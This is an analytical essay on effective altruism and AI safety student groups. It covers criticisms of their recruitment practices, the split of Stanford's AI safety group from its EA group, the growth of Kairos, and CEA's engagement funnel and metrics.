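- **Scripts.** Organisers introduced EA by reading out speeches that other people had written to win converts.
- **Records.** They kept details of private conversations in a contact database without asking.
- **Persuasion.** They tried to bring students to particular conclusions instead of explaining the ideas. One organiser admitted that, if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

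The scripts certainly existed. The Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, offered a ready-made introductory talk, and an EA resource site for groups offered slides with suggested wording. Both encouraged organisers to adapt the material. Defenders said that a local chapter of a climate organisation might well use a talk supplied by its national body, and that sororities and student newspapers also keep track of prospective members. One community builder from outside EA asks permission before taking notes and explains what they are for, which would deal with most of the objection to records. The wish to play moves on students is much more worrying, and asking permission would not address it, but the evidence for it is a single remark.

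Hawking then tried to explain why such habits would spread, using two imaginary students at their first session. Alice has argued with communists, the alt-right and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and expects strangers to have arguments she can't answer on the spot. She finds the ideas interesting, suspends judgement and challenges some assumptions. Bob doesn't know what to do with his life and would secretly like someone to tell him. The arguments thrill him and he rather hopes they are right, but he has no idea how he would find out if they were wrong.

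1. A funder or mentor judges the organiser by the number of highly engaged members the group produces.
2. The organiser has a few hours a week. An hour spent with Bob is more likely to produce a highly engaged member this year than an hour spent on Alice's objections.
3. Alice leaves, and nobody asks her why. Bob stays and brings his enthusiasm to the next event.
4. The organisers graduate and Bob takes over. He uses the arguments that convinced him, and has less practice in answering someone like Alice.
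5. The group still reports plenty of highly engaged members, so its funder sees no problem.

An invented example shows how easily the count can hide the loss. Suppose 100 students try a group each year, half of them like Alice and half like Bob. One Bob in five becomes highly engaged, whoever runs the group. An Alice's chance is proportional to the share of organisers who are Alices, from zero if none are to one in five if all are. The first organisers are half Alices and half Bobs, and the students who become highly engaged each year run the group the next year.

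| Year | Alices among the organisers | New Alices | New Bobs | New highly engaged members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 10 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.3 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.0 | 10 | 12.0 |

By the fourth year, the group recruits 60% fewer Alices than in the first, but its total recruitment has fallen by only 20%. A mentor could easily blame that smaller drop on a bad freshers' fair.

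The decline depends on the assumption that Bobs are worse than Alices at keeping sceptics. If an Alice always had a 10% chance of staying, the group would recruit five Alices and ten Bobs every year. It would still lose some sceptical newcomers, but it wouldn't get steadily worse. Hawking called the model speculative and was not confident that the decline was happening.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The movement's strategists wanted more committed members who also reasoned well and worked well together, but a student organiser with a year's experience mostly hears that there should be more committed members. CEA did use the number of committed members as a measure. In its *Retrospective* on its autumn 2022 accelerator, which supported 63 new university groups, CEA wrote that it was "quite happy" with the number of highly engaged members that the organisers had helped to "generate",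 though it was also exploring other metrics.

A member of the Global Challenges Project doubted that the metric was the main cause. He thought most student groups were too small and chaotic to optimise for anything. Organisers had a few spare hours a week, and it was easier to spend them with people who already agreed. If this is right, a better metric won't stop groups from losing Alice, and organisers need more time or more help with difficult questions.

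Another reader pointed out that one could as easily invent Cindy, an independent thinker who joins because she likes the debate, and Dennis, an aimless believer who signs up at the next stall. Someone who had seen discussions of over 100 candidates for EA jobs and grants said that how a person thinks usually mattered much more than whether they agreed. But those candidates had already got through the student groups or some other route, so people like Alice may not have been among them. Selectors may also tend to think people who share their conclusions reason well.

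### Pressure, poor reasoning and lost sceptics

Banerjee and Hawking each made several complaints, which need different evidence. A group that puts heavy pressure on students could still teach them to reason well, and a gentle group could drive away sceptics by never answering hard questions.

The evidence of pressure on individuals is almost entirely anecdotal. Another retreat attendee wrote that Banerjee's description matched their own experience almost disconcertingly, and that they had thought they were the only one. Someone else recalled a fairly new member of a university group saying they "should" put longtermism or AI safety first, when their real priority was mental health. If that is common, pressure changes what students say more than what they think, and a survey at the end of a course will overstate how many students the course has convinced. These accounts show that the pressure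 is real for some people, but they can't show how many, since people with a bad experience have more reason to comment on a post like this.

An exit survey would help. Hawking suggested offering pizza to students who drop out in return for their opinions. A group could ask them six months after they left whether they had felt free to disagree and what they thought would happen if they did. It should ask those who stayed the same questions, because some of them may also have felt pressure and put up with it.

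CEA's online course offers another way to test for pressure, because it uses the same handbook but participants have no campus club to impress. For this reason, a facilitator in Cyprus chose to lead online groups instead of founding a local one, and finds that participants defend their own views more freely. Researchers could record students' priorities before and after both kinds of course. If campus students moved toward AI much more often than online students with similar starting views, the social setting would be a likely cause.

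The evidence of poor reasoning is better, because some of it comes from CEA. McCurdy said that CEA most often declined to support a group because its organisers agreed with EA ideas but didn't understand them or the main arguments around them. McCurdy was describing many applications, and had good reason to describe the applicants more favourably. The statement also shows that CEA was trying to filter out such organisers. Weaker evidence comes from a commenter who had asked a few people working on longtermist projects for the strongest arguments against longtermism. None could say much, though they may have been tired or badly prepared.

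Students who left can't reveal much about how well the remaining ones reason. It would be more useful to ask everyone who finishes a course to write the best case against their own top cause, and have outsiders grade the answers. If students who chose AI did much worse than those who chose global health, Banerjee's suspicion about AI would look justified. If both did badly, the problem would be the course or how little anyone can learn in eight weeks.

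Evidence that groups lose independent thinkers is the hardest to collect because those people have left. Hawking, who already disliked the group, described four friends and a personal experience. The small study at the London School of Economics, in which more open-minded applicants engaged less, also suggests such a loss, but its result may be due to chance. About two and a half years after Hawking's post, someone in mid-career who had discovered the movement only six months earlier wrote that most of the complaints still applied.

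Groups could test this charge properly by giving every newcomer a short exercise at the first session, such as finding the flaws in an argument, and checking who is still there a year later. Suppose 30% of the easily convinced stay, compared with 15% of the sceptics. A study would need about 120 students of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The universities in CEA's pilot could reach that number if they pooled their newcomers. Interviews with the sceptics who left would then show whether the group had put them off or they had just preferred another activity.

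### The replies and what changed

William MacAskill agreed with much of Banerjee's post. He too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that he would think very differently in another social circle. He thought it was very hard for a group to seek the truth and try to change the world at the same time, because people who believe the end of the world is near will see anyone who disagrees as useless at best and possibly harmful. He thought local groups make this worse because they want to succeed, and new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions.

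He added that the movement's core researchers are often less certain than its atmosphere suggests. He said that most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford were sceptical of existential risk from AI, and he considered longtermism "highly non-obvious". His main proposal was to give AI safety its own movement.

Some organisers did not recognise their groups in Banerjee's description. The group at the University of Waterloo in Canada ran no introductory course and paid nobody. It helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier, whether or not they identified with EA. The Waterloo organiser thought the post should have been called "Columbia EA Needs Fixing". Banerjee had admitted that he knew other groups mainly from talking to organisers at selective American universities. But someone who had attended introductory seminars at Ivy League universities saw students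 evaluate the arguments in a fairly sophisticated way. Another student praised a facilitator who met each member one-on-one, asked whether EA had helped them think better and encouraged them to speak up for neglected causes. These favourable accounts are anecdotes too, but they are evidence against any claim that the format always produces pressure.

One commenter made a more uncomfortable defence, accepting that there is pressure but arguing that some of it is useful. Many people, the commenter argued, do normal things out of habit and need a push before they will act on an important idea. Afterwards, in the commenter's view, they are often grateful and wish it had happened sooner. The commenter admitted that others end up with beliefs they keep only because of their friends, and still wasn't sure that a group should always put good reasoning ahead of impact. But the people who later say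 they are grateful are the ones for whom the push worked, and an organiser can't tell beforehand whether a particular student will be one of them.

Others asked why it would be bad for AI to dominate EA groups if it really is the most important problem. Its importance could justify spending most of the money on AI but, as a reply pointed out, it doesn't justify telling students that which problem matters most is an open question and then encouraging only those who answer AI.

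CEA's response was sympathetic, though many of the measures it described were already in place. McCurdy apologised to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's summits, and explained that interviewers tested prospective organisers with counterarguments. Organisers now had to ask for stipends, which CEA was considering ending. A colleague who worked on the online courses promised to consider adding survey data on what EA members believe and material on deference and groupthink, but guessed that the problem came more from how people treat one another than from the readings.

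The programmes carried on much as before. That May, CEA had invited organisers to a five-day *University Group Organiser Summit* (2023) just before EA Global London, offering to pay for room, food and reasonable travel. Eight weeks after Banerjee's post, Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) reported in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?* that the team had run the summit and started another round of mentoring for more than 100 organisers. CEA has also paused a winter retreat for organisers and a summer internship, saying that both were relatively valuable but fitted its plans less well than other work.

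Banerjee got most of what he wanted on pay when Open Philanthropy stopped funding undergraduate organisers at the end of 2024. The incentive in Hawking's model has changed less, because the groups in CEA's pilot still have a yearly target for new highly engaged people.

Banerjee planned to spend the year after his resignation working out which cause he believed in. A Dave Banerjee with a computer science degree from Columbia, almost certainly the same person, now studies the risks of AI at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). According to his IAPS staff page, *Dave Banerjee*, he took several training programmes in AI safety and governance before joining, and he is now a mentor at MATS. He may have examined the arguments on his own and found them convincing after all, or the retreat may have set him on a path that he would not otherwise have considered. A survey of people in the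 field could count him as a success for Columbia's group in either case.

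## Stanford and the separate AI safety groups

By the time Banerjee published his criticism in August 2023, students at several universities had set up clubs that recruited only for AI safety. Stanford's club grew out of the EA group and an academic initiative on existential risk, and its founder published the recruitment plan in advance.

### From a class on extinction to MATS

In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, began planning a class for Stanford freshmen on preventing human extinction. Their partnership led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a collaboration between faculty and students that began in May 2020. SERI had received over $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, and $185,000 from two smaller funders, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.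 It paid students to do summer research. It also ran reading groups on biosecurity, AI safety and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, according to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a profile for donors.

MATS, now one of the main training programmes for AI safety researchers, also started at Stanford. According to 80,000 Hours, students there first ran it as a part-time project. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for a two-month programme in which students would work under a mentor on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, who had worked on SERI's hackathons and summer research, ran the first round. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 for the second round, about five times as much. According to the ARM Fund's *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*, the mentors by then included researchers at Anthropic,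 DeepMind and OpenAI.

Meanwhile the EA group was focusing more on AI. In the 2021–22 academic year it invited more AI speakers to its Monday dinners, held retreats on alignment and ran a reading course on it. Mukobi writes in *The Tree of Life* that emails about an AI speaker brought in students the organisers had never met, some of whom had heard of the introductory EA fellowship and decided not to apply. The organisers also noticed that committed members who came to think AI was the most pressing problem often did not know how to help. Others complained that the group seemed to be only about AI and had no space for other causes.

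In spring 2022 the organisers therefore split off a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. They hoped the EA group could return to comparing causes and the new group could reach students who would never join an EA club.

### The tree

Gabriel Mukobi, the computer science student who founded the new group, had come to AI through EA. He cared about animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Then he joined Stanford's EA club, and by 2022 progress in AI had made the warnings seem prescient to him.

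That summer Mukobi drew his plan as a tree. The soil was the Stanford students who might be useful. Organisers would reach them through mass emails, other clubs and short announcements at the start of lectures. They would invite everyone to a one-hour introduction with free food and books, held early in the term before students had filled their schedules. The roots were a reading course, on either alignment or AI policy, for anyone who signed up. Mukobi expected many students to discover during the course that they didn't want to work on AI safety, and he didn't consider this a failure.

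Students who finished the course, stayed interested and seemed promising would move into the trunk as core members. They would get regular one-on-ones, retreat invitations and weekly work sessions where they told each other their goals. By then organisers would have stopped testing them and would "do everything we can to get you an impactful job". Those jobs were the branches, and Mukobi hoped the people in them would come back to mentor students.

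He estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students, meet five core members and run one event, so four organisers could handle 64 readers and 20 core members at a time. His main measure of success was the number of students who would not have gone into AI safety without the group. This is a better target than the number of highly engaged members because it measures the difference the group made, but he didn't explain how to estimate it. He also argued that the plan would be worthwhile even if it produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, since far more people already worked on capabilities.

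Mukobi described most of this as educated guesses. In June 2023 he added a note that the group's first year had gone well but diverged significantly from the plan. The tree is therefore better evidence of how an organiser thought about recruits than of what happened to them.

### The Washington Post's account

In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku made Mukobi's group the main example in an article for The Washington Post, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. Tiku described wealthy technology donors recruiting "an army of elite college students" to fight rogue AI. Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a talent pipeline, and its fellowship offered student leaders up to $80,000 a year. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in 18 months. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics work, told Tiku that fears of rogue AI had "hijacked" the conversation and drawn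 attention away from harms such as racist algorithms.

Edwards worried more specifically that students were learning the subject from online forums, where comments took the place of peer review. He described this as an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". He thought an AI takeover would be impossible for 20 or 30 years because too many humans were involved in running things. Luby, who taught the same class, found the warnings persuasive and had rearranged his lessons to show that the risks were imminent. Both professors helped students take extinction seriously, but they disagreed about AI, which is a reason to doubt that careful study of the question must lead to the organisers' view.

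*Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023) opened a discussion of the article on the movement's forum, where the main objections came from the funder. Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy accepted the half billion dollars as a fair total for eight years of spending on AI, but said that under 5% of it, or less than $25 million, had gone to student groups, courses and the like. The $80,000 was for someone organising full-time in an expensive city, and most grants were much smaller. Nearly all groups also spent far less than the $100,000 a year that Tiku gave as the maximum for expenses. One typical budget was about $7,500, most of it for food and an annual retreat.

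Readers disagreed about the tone. Nathan Young thought it fairly supportive, but Jeff Kaufman did not, and pointed to phrases such as "dorm-room musings". Kaufman also objected that Tiku called rogue AI "purely hypothetical" but didn't say the same of the autonomous weapons that worried Edwards.

Tiku's figures were accurate as maximums, but readers could easily mistake them for normal pay. Her most damaging quotation, that Mukobi would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", also lost some context, and without it sounds like a plan to keep critics away from students. In the original, Mukobi meant to wait only until the group had a better reputation, and he still planned to ask professors for a few minutes in their lectures. Even so, the delay makes Edwards's complaint more plausible, because it meant putting off contact with the experts most likely to disagree with the group.

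### Why organisers wanted separate groups

*AI safety field building vs EA CB* (2023) gives the fullest case for separation. A former leader of both SERI and Stanford's EA group wrote it after a year of helping to run AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard. At MIT, the AI programmes drew about five times as many applications as the EA ones with similar advertising effort. About two dozen of the AI applicants had done very well in international science competitions or had serious research experience, and very few people like them came to EA events. The pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge was similar, though slightly weaker.

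Applicant numbers don't show how many people go on to careers in the field. With five times as many applicants, the AI group would produce more entrants unless EA applicants were at least five times as likely to enter the field. If 2% of the AI group's applicants did so, the EA group would need 10% to match it. That is possible, since someone who has accepted a demanding moral argument may be more willing to change career. The comparison is also from the year ChatGPT appeared and FTX collapsed, so those events may explain part of the ratio.

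The former Stanford organiser gave other reasons too:

- Many people who work on AI risk don't do so out of concern for all future generations, so a recruiter doesn't have to persuade them of EA's moral views first.
- Graduate students and professors had engaged more with AI safety groups, which discuss their own subject.
- Organisers have to learn about AI, so they can move into research or policy later.
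- EA's reputation had suffered, and spending on retreats or salaries looks less odd when nobody calls it charity.

The direct appeal that Claire Zabel favoured is also more candid, because an organiser who makes it does not have to start by talking about malaria nets.

The case for separation assumes that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that. The former organiser also acknowledged that AI safety groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning than EA groups, and that emphasising it there felt "slightly unnatural". Many of the people the organiser expected to achieve most had started in EA and would not have joined an AI club first.

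### What an AI safety group does

A typical introductory course lasts about seven weeks. The technical version covers the basics of machine learning, why advanced AI might be dangerous, and methods for supervising systems that are better than humans at a task. The policy version covers how governments and companies might control the technology. Experienced organisers recommend reading printed papers during the session, much as Harvard EA does, though many groups still set the reading as homework.

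| | EA group | AI safety group |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Which problem should I work on? | How can we make advanced AI safe? |
| Introductory course | Charity, animals, existential risk, AI | Alignment or AI policy |
| Admission | Often open to anyone who commits the time | Often selective, sometimes with a machine learning requirement |
| Next steps | Conferences, retreats, career advice | Paper discussions, coding workshops, research programmes |
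| Main source of mentoring | CEA | Kairos |

Groups that have tried to run their own research projects have had mixed results at best, because few undergraduates can supervise research. Many groups therefore send members to MATS or to SPAR, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Local groups concentrate on in-person activities such as courses, dinners and social events.

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team helped set this pattern. Mukobi borrowed heavily from the plans of Alexander Davies, who was building the Harvard group, and of an organiser at Georgia Tech. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project to start new groups, counts Harvard's among a few that grew from paper-reading circles into some of the field's strongest sources of talent. 80,000 Hours cites the Harvard group as an example of how a university group can greatly increase the number of students entering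 the field, but warns that such groups easily fall apart without strong organisers.

Organisers' careers are easier to trace than those of ordinary members. Mukobi went on to research technical AI governance, which includes testing language models and preventing their misuse. Jeremy Kintana, who directed another student group, WAISI, now works at Kairos. Both had spent far more time on their groups than a student who takes one course, so their careers are weak evidence of the effect of that course.

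### Growth and Kairos

In mid-2022 only about 16 student groups ran substantial AI safety programmes, and most of those were EA clubs. By that November there were about 30, and by autumn 2024 about 70 AI safety groups worldwide. Only the 2022 counts include EA clubs, so the number of separate AI safety groups grew even faster than the totals did. In mid-2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative counted groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities. The initiative's organisers look for capable students who have never considered starting a group and offer to do some of the early work for them.

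Kairos, founded in mid-2024, now supports most of these groups. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its own programme for university groups and handed Kairos the funding of most AI safety groups, saying that organisers needed more active support than a foundation could give. According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), organisers would get $500 to start a group, a budget they draw up with a mentor, regular advice and, for some graduate students, a stipend. Only AI safety and AI policy groups can apply, and Kairos refers EA groups to CEA.

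Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund two years of work (Kairos 2026). By Gertler's figures, this is more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on student groups and courses in the eight years to 2023, although Kairos also runs SPAR, workshops and a new incubator. Its staff grew from three in January 2026 to 12, and Pathfinder grew from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

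Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after taking part in its programmes. It had an AI agent search for former participants and then checked each case by hand. It believes that it caused a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the people had been involved with no other programme. But those people may have needed only one programme, or none, to enter the field, and Kairos has no comparison group to show how many would have done so anyway.

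The pipeline mostly produces researchers. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for the field, put the 2026 figures at about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others. Most Pathfinder participants have also gone into research, though running a group has prepared them for recruiting and management. In April 2026 Kairos argued that a shortage of such generalists had become the field's biggest gap. The imbalance isn't surprising, since groups introduce the field through technical papers and select for machine learning skills. Given the shortage of supervisors that MATS found, a group might now help more by recruiting students of management or government.

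Kairos is also building Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants. Candidates can see everything on their profiles, add to it or opt out. This addresses much of Theo Hawking's complaint about organisers who kept private notes on students, though successive employers could now see the same poor assessment of a candidate.

### Whether AI safety should leave EA

In August 2023, William MacAskill replied to Banerjee in the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, extending the question of separate AI safety groups from campuses to the whole movement. He worried that AI safety would "end up eating EA". Global health, animal welfare and to some extent pandemic preparedness had their own movements before EA took an interest in them, whereas AI safety had largely grown up inside EA. If AI safety had its own organisations, EA could go back to asking how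 to do the most good and offer several answers. He thought this would be valuable even to people who put AI first, because the case for AI safety might turn out to be wrong in important ways, or the problem might attract so much attention that it no longer needed EA's help.

One commenter strongly disagreed, writing that some people reach AI safety by applying EA's principles and that pushing them out would betray those principles. The commenter also argued that EA should be proud of noticing the problem early, which was evidence that its methods worked. The commenter wanted to protect EA by investing in teaching its basic ideas, and thought it made no sense to take time and money from EA groups to stop AI from dominating them. Another commenter feared that separation would make groupthink worse, since people with different priorities at least met at the same conferences.

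Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, took up the question a month later and favoured letting the two become more separate. Michael Plant compared EA to a university, where people learn about their options and then leave to do something else. If so, members who leave for AI safety are like students who graduate, and their leaving isn't a failure. But a commenter called Lilly pointed out that people in global health have many other places to go, and that some at EA conferences were already unsure they belonged there. If they leave first, newcomers to EA will find that most of the people left to advise them recommend AI safety.

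Something like this has since begun to happen. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, the source EA members most often credit with getting them involved, decided to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. CEA responded that it would keep its principles-first policy and try to fill some of the gaps. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

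By October 2025, MacAskill was instead arguing, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, that EA should take on neglected questions about a world with AGI, such as whether AI systems can suffer and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He observed that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campus, but he didn't want EA to fade away or retreat to poverty and animals. He suggested that perhaps 30% or more of an EA curriculum should cover causes outside the usual four of AI safety, pandemics, animals and global health.

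CEA's handbook already gave about 30% of its space to longtermism and existential risk. If the new topics displaced all the existing material equally, about half of the course would concern AI and the long-term future. The proposal would give EA groups something AI safety groups don't offer, but it would be little help to a student who wants to compare working on AI with working on malaria.

MacAskill also reported an argument that people with an EA outlook do far more for AI safety than others, because they look for important work that nobody is doing. Many of his examples were confidential. The people he could name, such as Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, are impressive, but most of them entered the field when EA was one of the few ways in. A fair comparison would be between people who joined in the same year through the two kinds of group.

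### The revived club at Penn

AI safety drew organisers away from the EA group at the University of Pennsylvania, but no AI safety group replaced it. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (April 2026) follows Hazem Hassan, a first-year student who arrived hoping to join the EA club and found nobody in its online chat. By 2024 the organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Hassan restarted the club. At its first general meeting he compared the cost of training a guide dog with the cost of surgery to prevent blindness, as an organiser might have done ten years earlier. Penn still had no AI safety group in mid-2026, when the AI Safety Seeding Initiative listed it as a priority university.

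Hassan's interests are moving the same way as his predecessors'. He had planned to become an entrepreneur and give money away, but is now considering a career in AI safety, partly because of a forecasting study by the Penn professor Philip Tetlock. In it, even sceptical forecasters estimated a 7.6% chance that by 2100 AI would either kill more than half of humanity or push average happiness below 4 out of 10. Hassan compared this to a one-in-13 chance that half of everybody dies, but the 7.6% also includes the milder outcome.

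When Hassan asked the EA Forum for help with the club, one reply praised it as a way to create "value-aligned, high-agency kids" for the movement. Hassan accepts that leading a club multiplies his impact, and also hopes it will be fun. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's EA club, was uncomfortable with the aim of multiplying impact. CEA gave her club money and mentors, and the mentors seemed to Lin keen to win converts. She found EA interesting but quit, and told the magazine, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt".

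Some students now meet the arguments about AI before they can join either kind of club. Evan Osgood, another Penn student, spent 12 days at the Atlas Fellowship in Berkeley the summer before his last year of high school. In 2022 the programme chose 100 teenagers from over 4,000 applicants, and it offered scholarships of up to $50,000. Researchers taught a class on alignment there. Osgood left convinced and now works on AI security. Samuel Ratnam, also an Atlas fellow, later took part in Non-Trivial, another programme for high school students, and said its worksheets seem to "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He returned to Non-Trivial as a facilitator, tried to persuade others in turn, and now does alignment research. Students like these already know the arguments when they reach a university AI safety group, and they may have settled on an answer before an EA group poses its open question.

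### A stated aim and a missing comparison

Running separate AI safety groups largely resolves the objection that organisers hide their aims. Mukobi's email to Stanford students in September 2022 warned of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", so students who came for the free bubble tea had been told the subject. He didn't mention EA or longtermism, but that seems acceptable because a student can judge the evidence about AI without knowing which philosophy led the organiser to it. It would matter more if a group didn't tell members who funded it.

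Candour also depends on the organisers, who don't all agree how far it should go. Some early advice was to leave "existential risk" out of publicity to look mainstream. Organisers from several AI safety groups voted on such questions in August 2024. Nine thought advertising should mention catastrophic risk, and almost nobody disagreed. But about eight rejected the statement that outreach should be as truthful as possible even if it sounded gloomy, and only three or four accepted it. Because the statement combined truthfulness with gloom, those who rejected it may have objected only to the gloom.

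The comparison of causes is harder to preserve. An AI safety group teaches students to set priorities, but only among ways of working on AI. This is probably no great loss for a computer science student whose other offer is from a bank. It matters much more for someone choosing between AI policy and public health, who would have to hear the case for public health elsewhere. If the AI group has displaced the EA group, there may be no club on campus that makes that case.

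Students may also have less time to consider other work. Kairos used to expect its most promising participants to take one to three years to start doing useful work, and now expects five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, and reports that more people are taking serious risks to move into the field, including dropping out of university. An AI safety group could spend one session of its course on the best case for working on something else, presented by someone who does that work.

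## The Centre for Effective Altruism's return to growth

Once AI safety groups were recruiting students directly, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had to decide what purpose it still served. After the FTX collapse, its board looked for a new chief executive and was open to a change of direction. Zachary Robinson, who took the job in February 2024, decided against closing CEA, breaking it up, renaming it or turning it into an AI organisation.

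In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (August 2024), Robinson distinguished EA from AI safety, longtermism and effective giving. Robinson argued that EA is valuable because it asks how people can best help others and gives them tools to work out an answer. These tools include scope sensitivity and attention to tradeoffs, which students learn about at the start of the introductory fellowship. One commenter objected that CEA had stated the same principles for years and that they were too vague to show what it would do differently.

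### Growth as a way back from FTX

CEA spent 2024 rebuilding rather than trying to grow, cutting about a quarter of its costs and hiring more than 20 people. Its strategy for 2025 and 2026, written by Zach Robinson and CEA's chief of staff, made growth the "cornerstone" of EA's recovery. CEA also planned to improve EA's public image, find more donors and strengthen its own organization.

The Centre for Effective Altruism gave two reasons for growth. The first was that people who adopt EA's principles do good through their careers and donations, so it would be better to have more of them. The second was that growth would show funders, members and outsiders that EA had survived FTX's collapse and was worth joining.

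They thought growth was achievable because participation in many of CEA's programmes had fallen only modestly, even though CEA had cut spending and wasn't trying to grow. Preliminary data suggested that the movement was still larger in 2025 than in 2021, before FTX's money arrived. Leading figures interviewed by CEA also broadly agreed that EA should grow faster. Their agreement is weaker evidence, since many of them presumably hire or raise money through EA.

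### What puts a person in each tier

Jessica McCurdy led the growth work at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) until leaving in 2026. McCurdy's *Growing requires growth* (2026) describes how CEA designed a funnel of six tiers and introduced "must-hit" targets, after years in which some of its teams had no goals. In February 2026, CEA published results for four of the tiers.

| Tier | What places a person in it | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
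|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Viewing three or more pages of the main website, clicking a link in the newsletter, logging in to the EA Forum, or attending a virtual event, an EA Summit or a group's introductory event | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
| Actively Involved | Attending an EAGx, finishing an online course or introductory fellowship, reading at least 20 Forum posts and writing something there, or clicking on three or more listings on CEA's opportunities board | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
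| Committing to Impact | Attending EA Global, or being a highly engaged member of a group that CEA supports | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
| Actualizing Impact | Holding a job that CEA classes as high-impact, after recent contact with its programmes | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | 20% |

CEA reports 25% growth in each of the first three tiers, which is consistent with its totals because those are rounded. Its target for 2025 was 7.5–10%. For 2026, it added a tier below the existing ones for people who have only heard of EA, and began defining one above them for the movement's leaders.

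In 2018 CEA kept engagement and impact in separate models and admitted that the link between them was uncertain. The new funnel puts them on one scale, from website visits to a high-impact job.

CEA starts a new count each year and includes anyone in a higher tier in the tiers below, so an EA Global attendee appears in three. The two lower tiers grew even without this overlap. The number of people who were exploring and went no further rose 23%, from about 39,000 to 48,000, and the number who were actively involved but not committing rose 24%, from about 4,100 to 5,100.

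The individual counts are more uneven. The table leaves out those for conferences, Summits, courses and fellowships.

| People who | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed three or more website pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | 30% | 30% |
| Clicked a newsletter link | 12,354 | 14,535 | 18% | 18% |
| Logged in to the Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | 1% | 1% |
| Attended a virtual event | 1,230 | 2,630 | 114% | 114% |
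| Attended an introductory event, main support programme | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | 50% | 50% |
| Attended an introductory event, pilot universities | 205 | 638 | 211% | 211% |
| Read 20 Forum posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% | 0% |
| Clicked on three opportunities | 504 | 1,273 | 153% | 153% |
| Were highly engaged, main support programme | about 200 | about 275 | 38% | 135% |
| Were highly engaged, pilot universities | 36 | 84 | 133% | 233% |

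The last two printed percentages are wrong in the same way as the one for fellowship graduates. The errors don't affect the tier totals, but they greatly exaggerate how fast student groups are producing committed members.

The Exploring tier grew by about 11,000 people, and about 9,200 of that increase came from people who viewed three or more pages of the website. CEA redesigned the site in 2025, so some visitors may have clicked on more pages without being any more interested in EA. The increases in the next two tiers are more convincing, because most of the actions that count towards them take a weekend or several weeks.

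CEA also lists among its results the revival of several pilot university groups, including Stanford EA. When Stanford's organisers moved their AI work into a separate group in 2022, they hoped the EA group could go back to comparing causes, but it evidently declined. CEA doesn't explain why or give figures for Stanford alone, and student groups often fail simply because their organisers graduate. McCurdy says the pilot aims to have good groups at top universities "year over year", so Stanford's revival will meet that aim only if the group continues after the students who restarted it leave.

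### The jobs in the top tier

CEA counts a person as Actualizing Impact if they used a CEA programme in the previous three calendar years and hold a job this year that CEA, using public LinkedIn data, classes as high-impact. The first condition is easy to meet. Taken literally, the rules would put a civil servant in this top tier if they clicked on one newsletter link in 2023 and moved into pandemic preparedness in 2025 on a colleague's advice.

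The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) states that this measure is "not a causal analysis", and that other programmes also help people change careers. About 30% of the tier's growth came from people who already had a high-impact job and were new to CEA, so only about 315 of the roughly 450 people added in 2025 had moved into such a job. The 20% figure is partly a projection, because a problem at CEA's data supplier cut off the data in November.

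The timing is another reason for caution. CEA's best guess is that this tier also grew by about 20% in 2024, even though most of CEA's programmes had been shrinking. People who discovered EA during the boom of 2021 and 2022 may only now be finding jobs, or there may be more jobs because the AI safety field has been hiring. If the boom is the main cause, growth could slow in the 2026 figures, when the three-year window no longer includes 2022.

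CEA has not published how many of the 2,700 jobs concern catastrophic risks. It has already had to classify the jobs, so it could probably sort them by cause easily. Until it does, its main measure of success can't show how much its recruiting contributes to work on existential risk. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson says that EA currently emphasises AI safety most but that global health has received much more money for years. Funding is a poor guide to jobs, however, because a large grant for malaria nets can employ fewer people than a small research institute.

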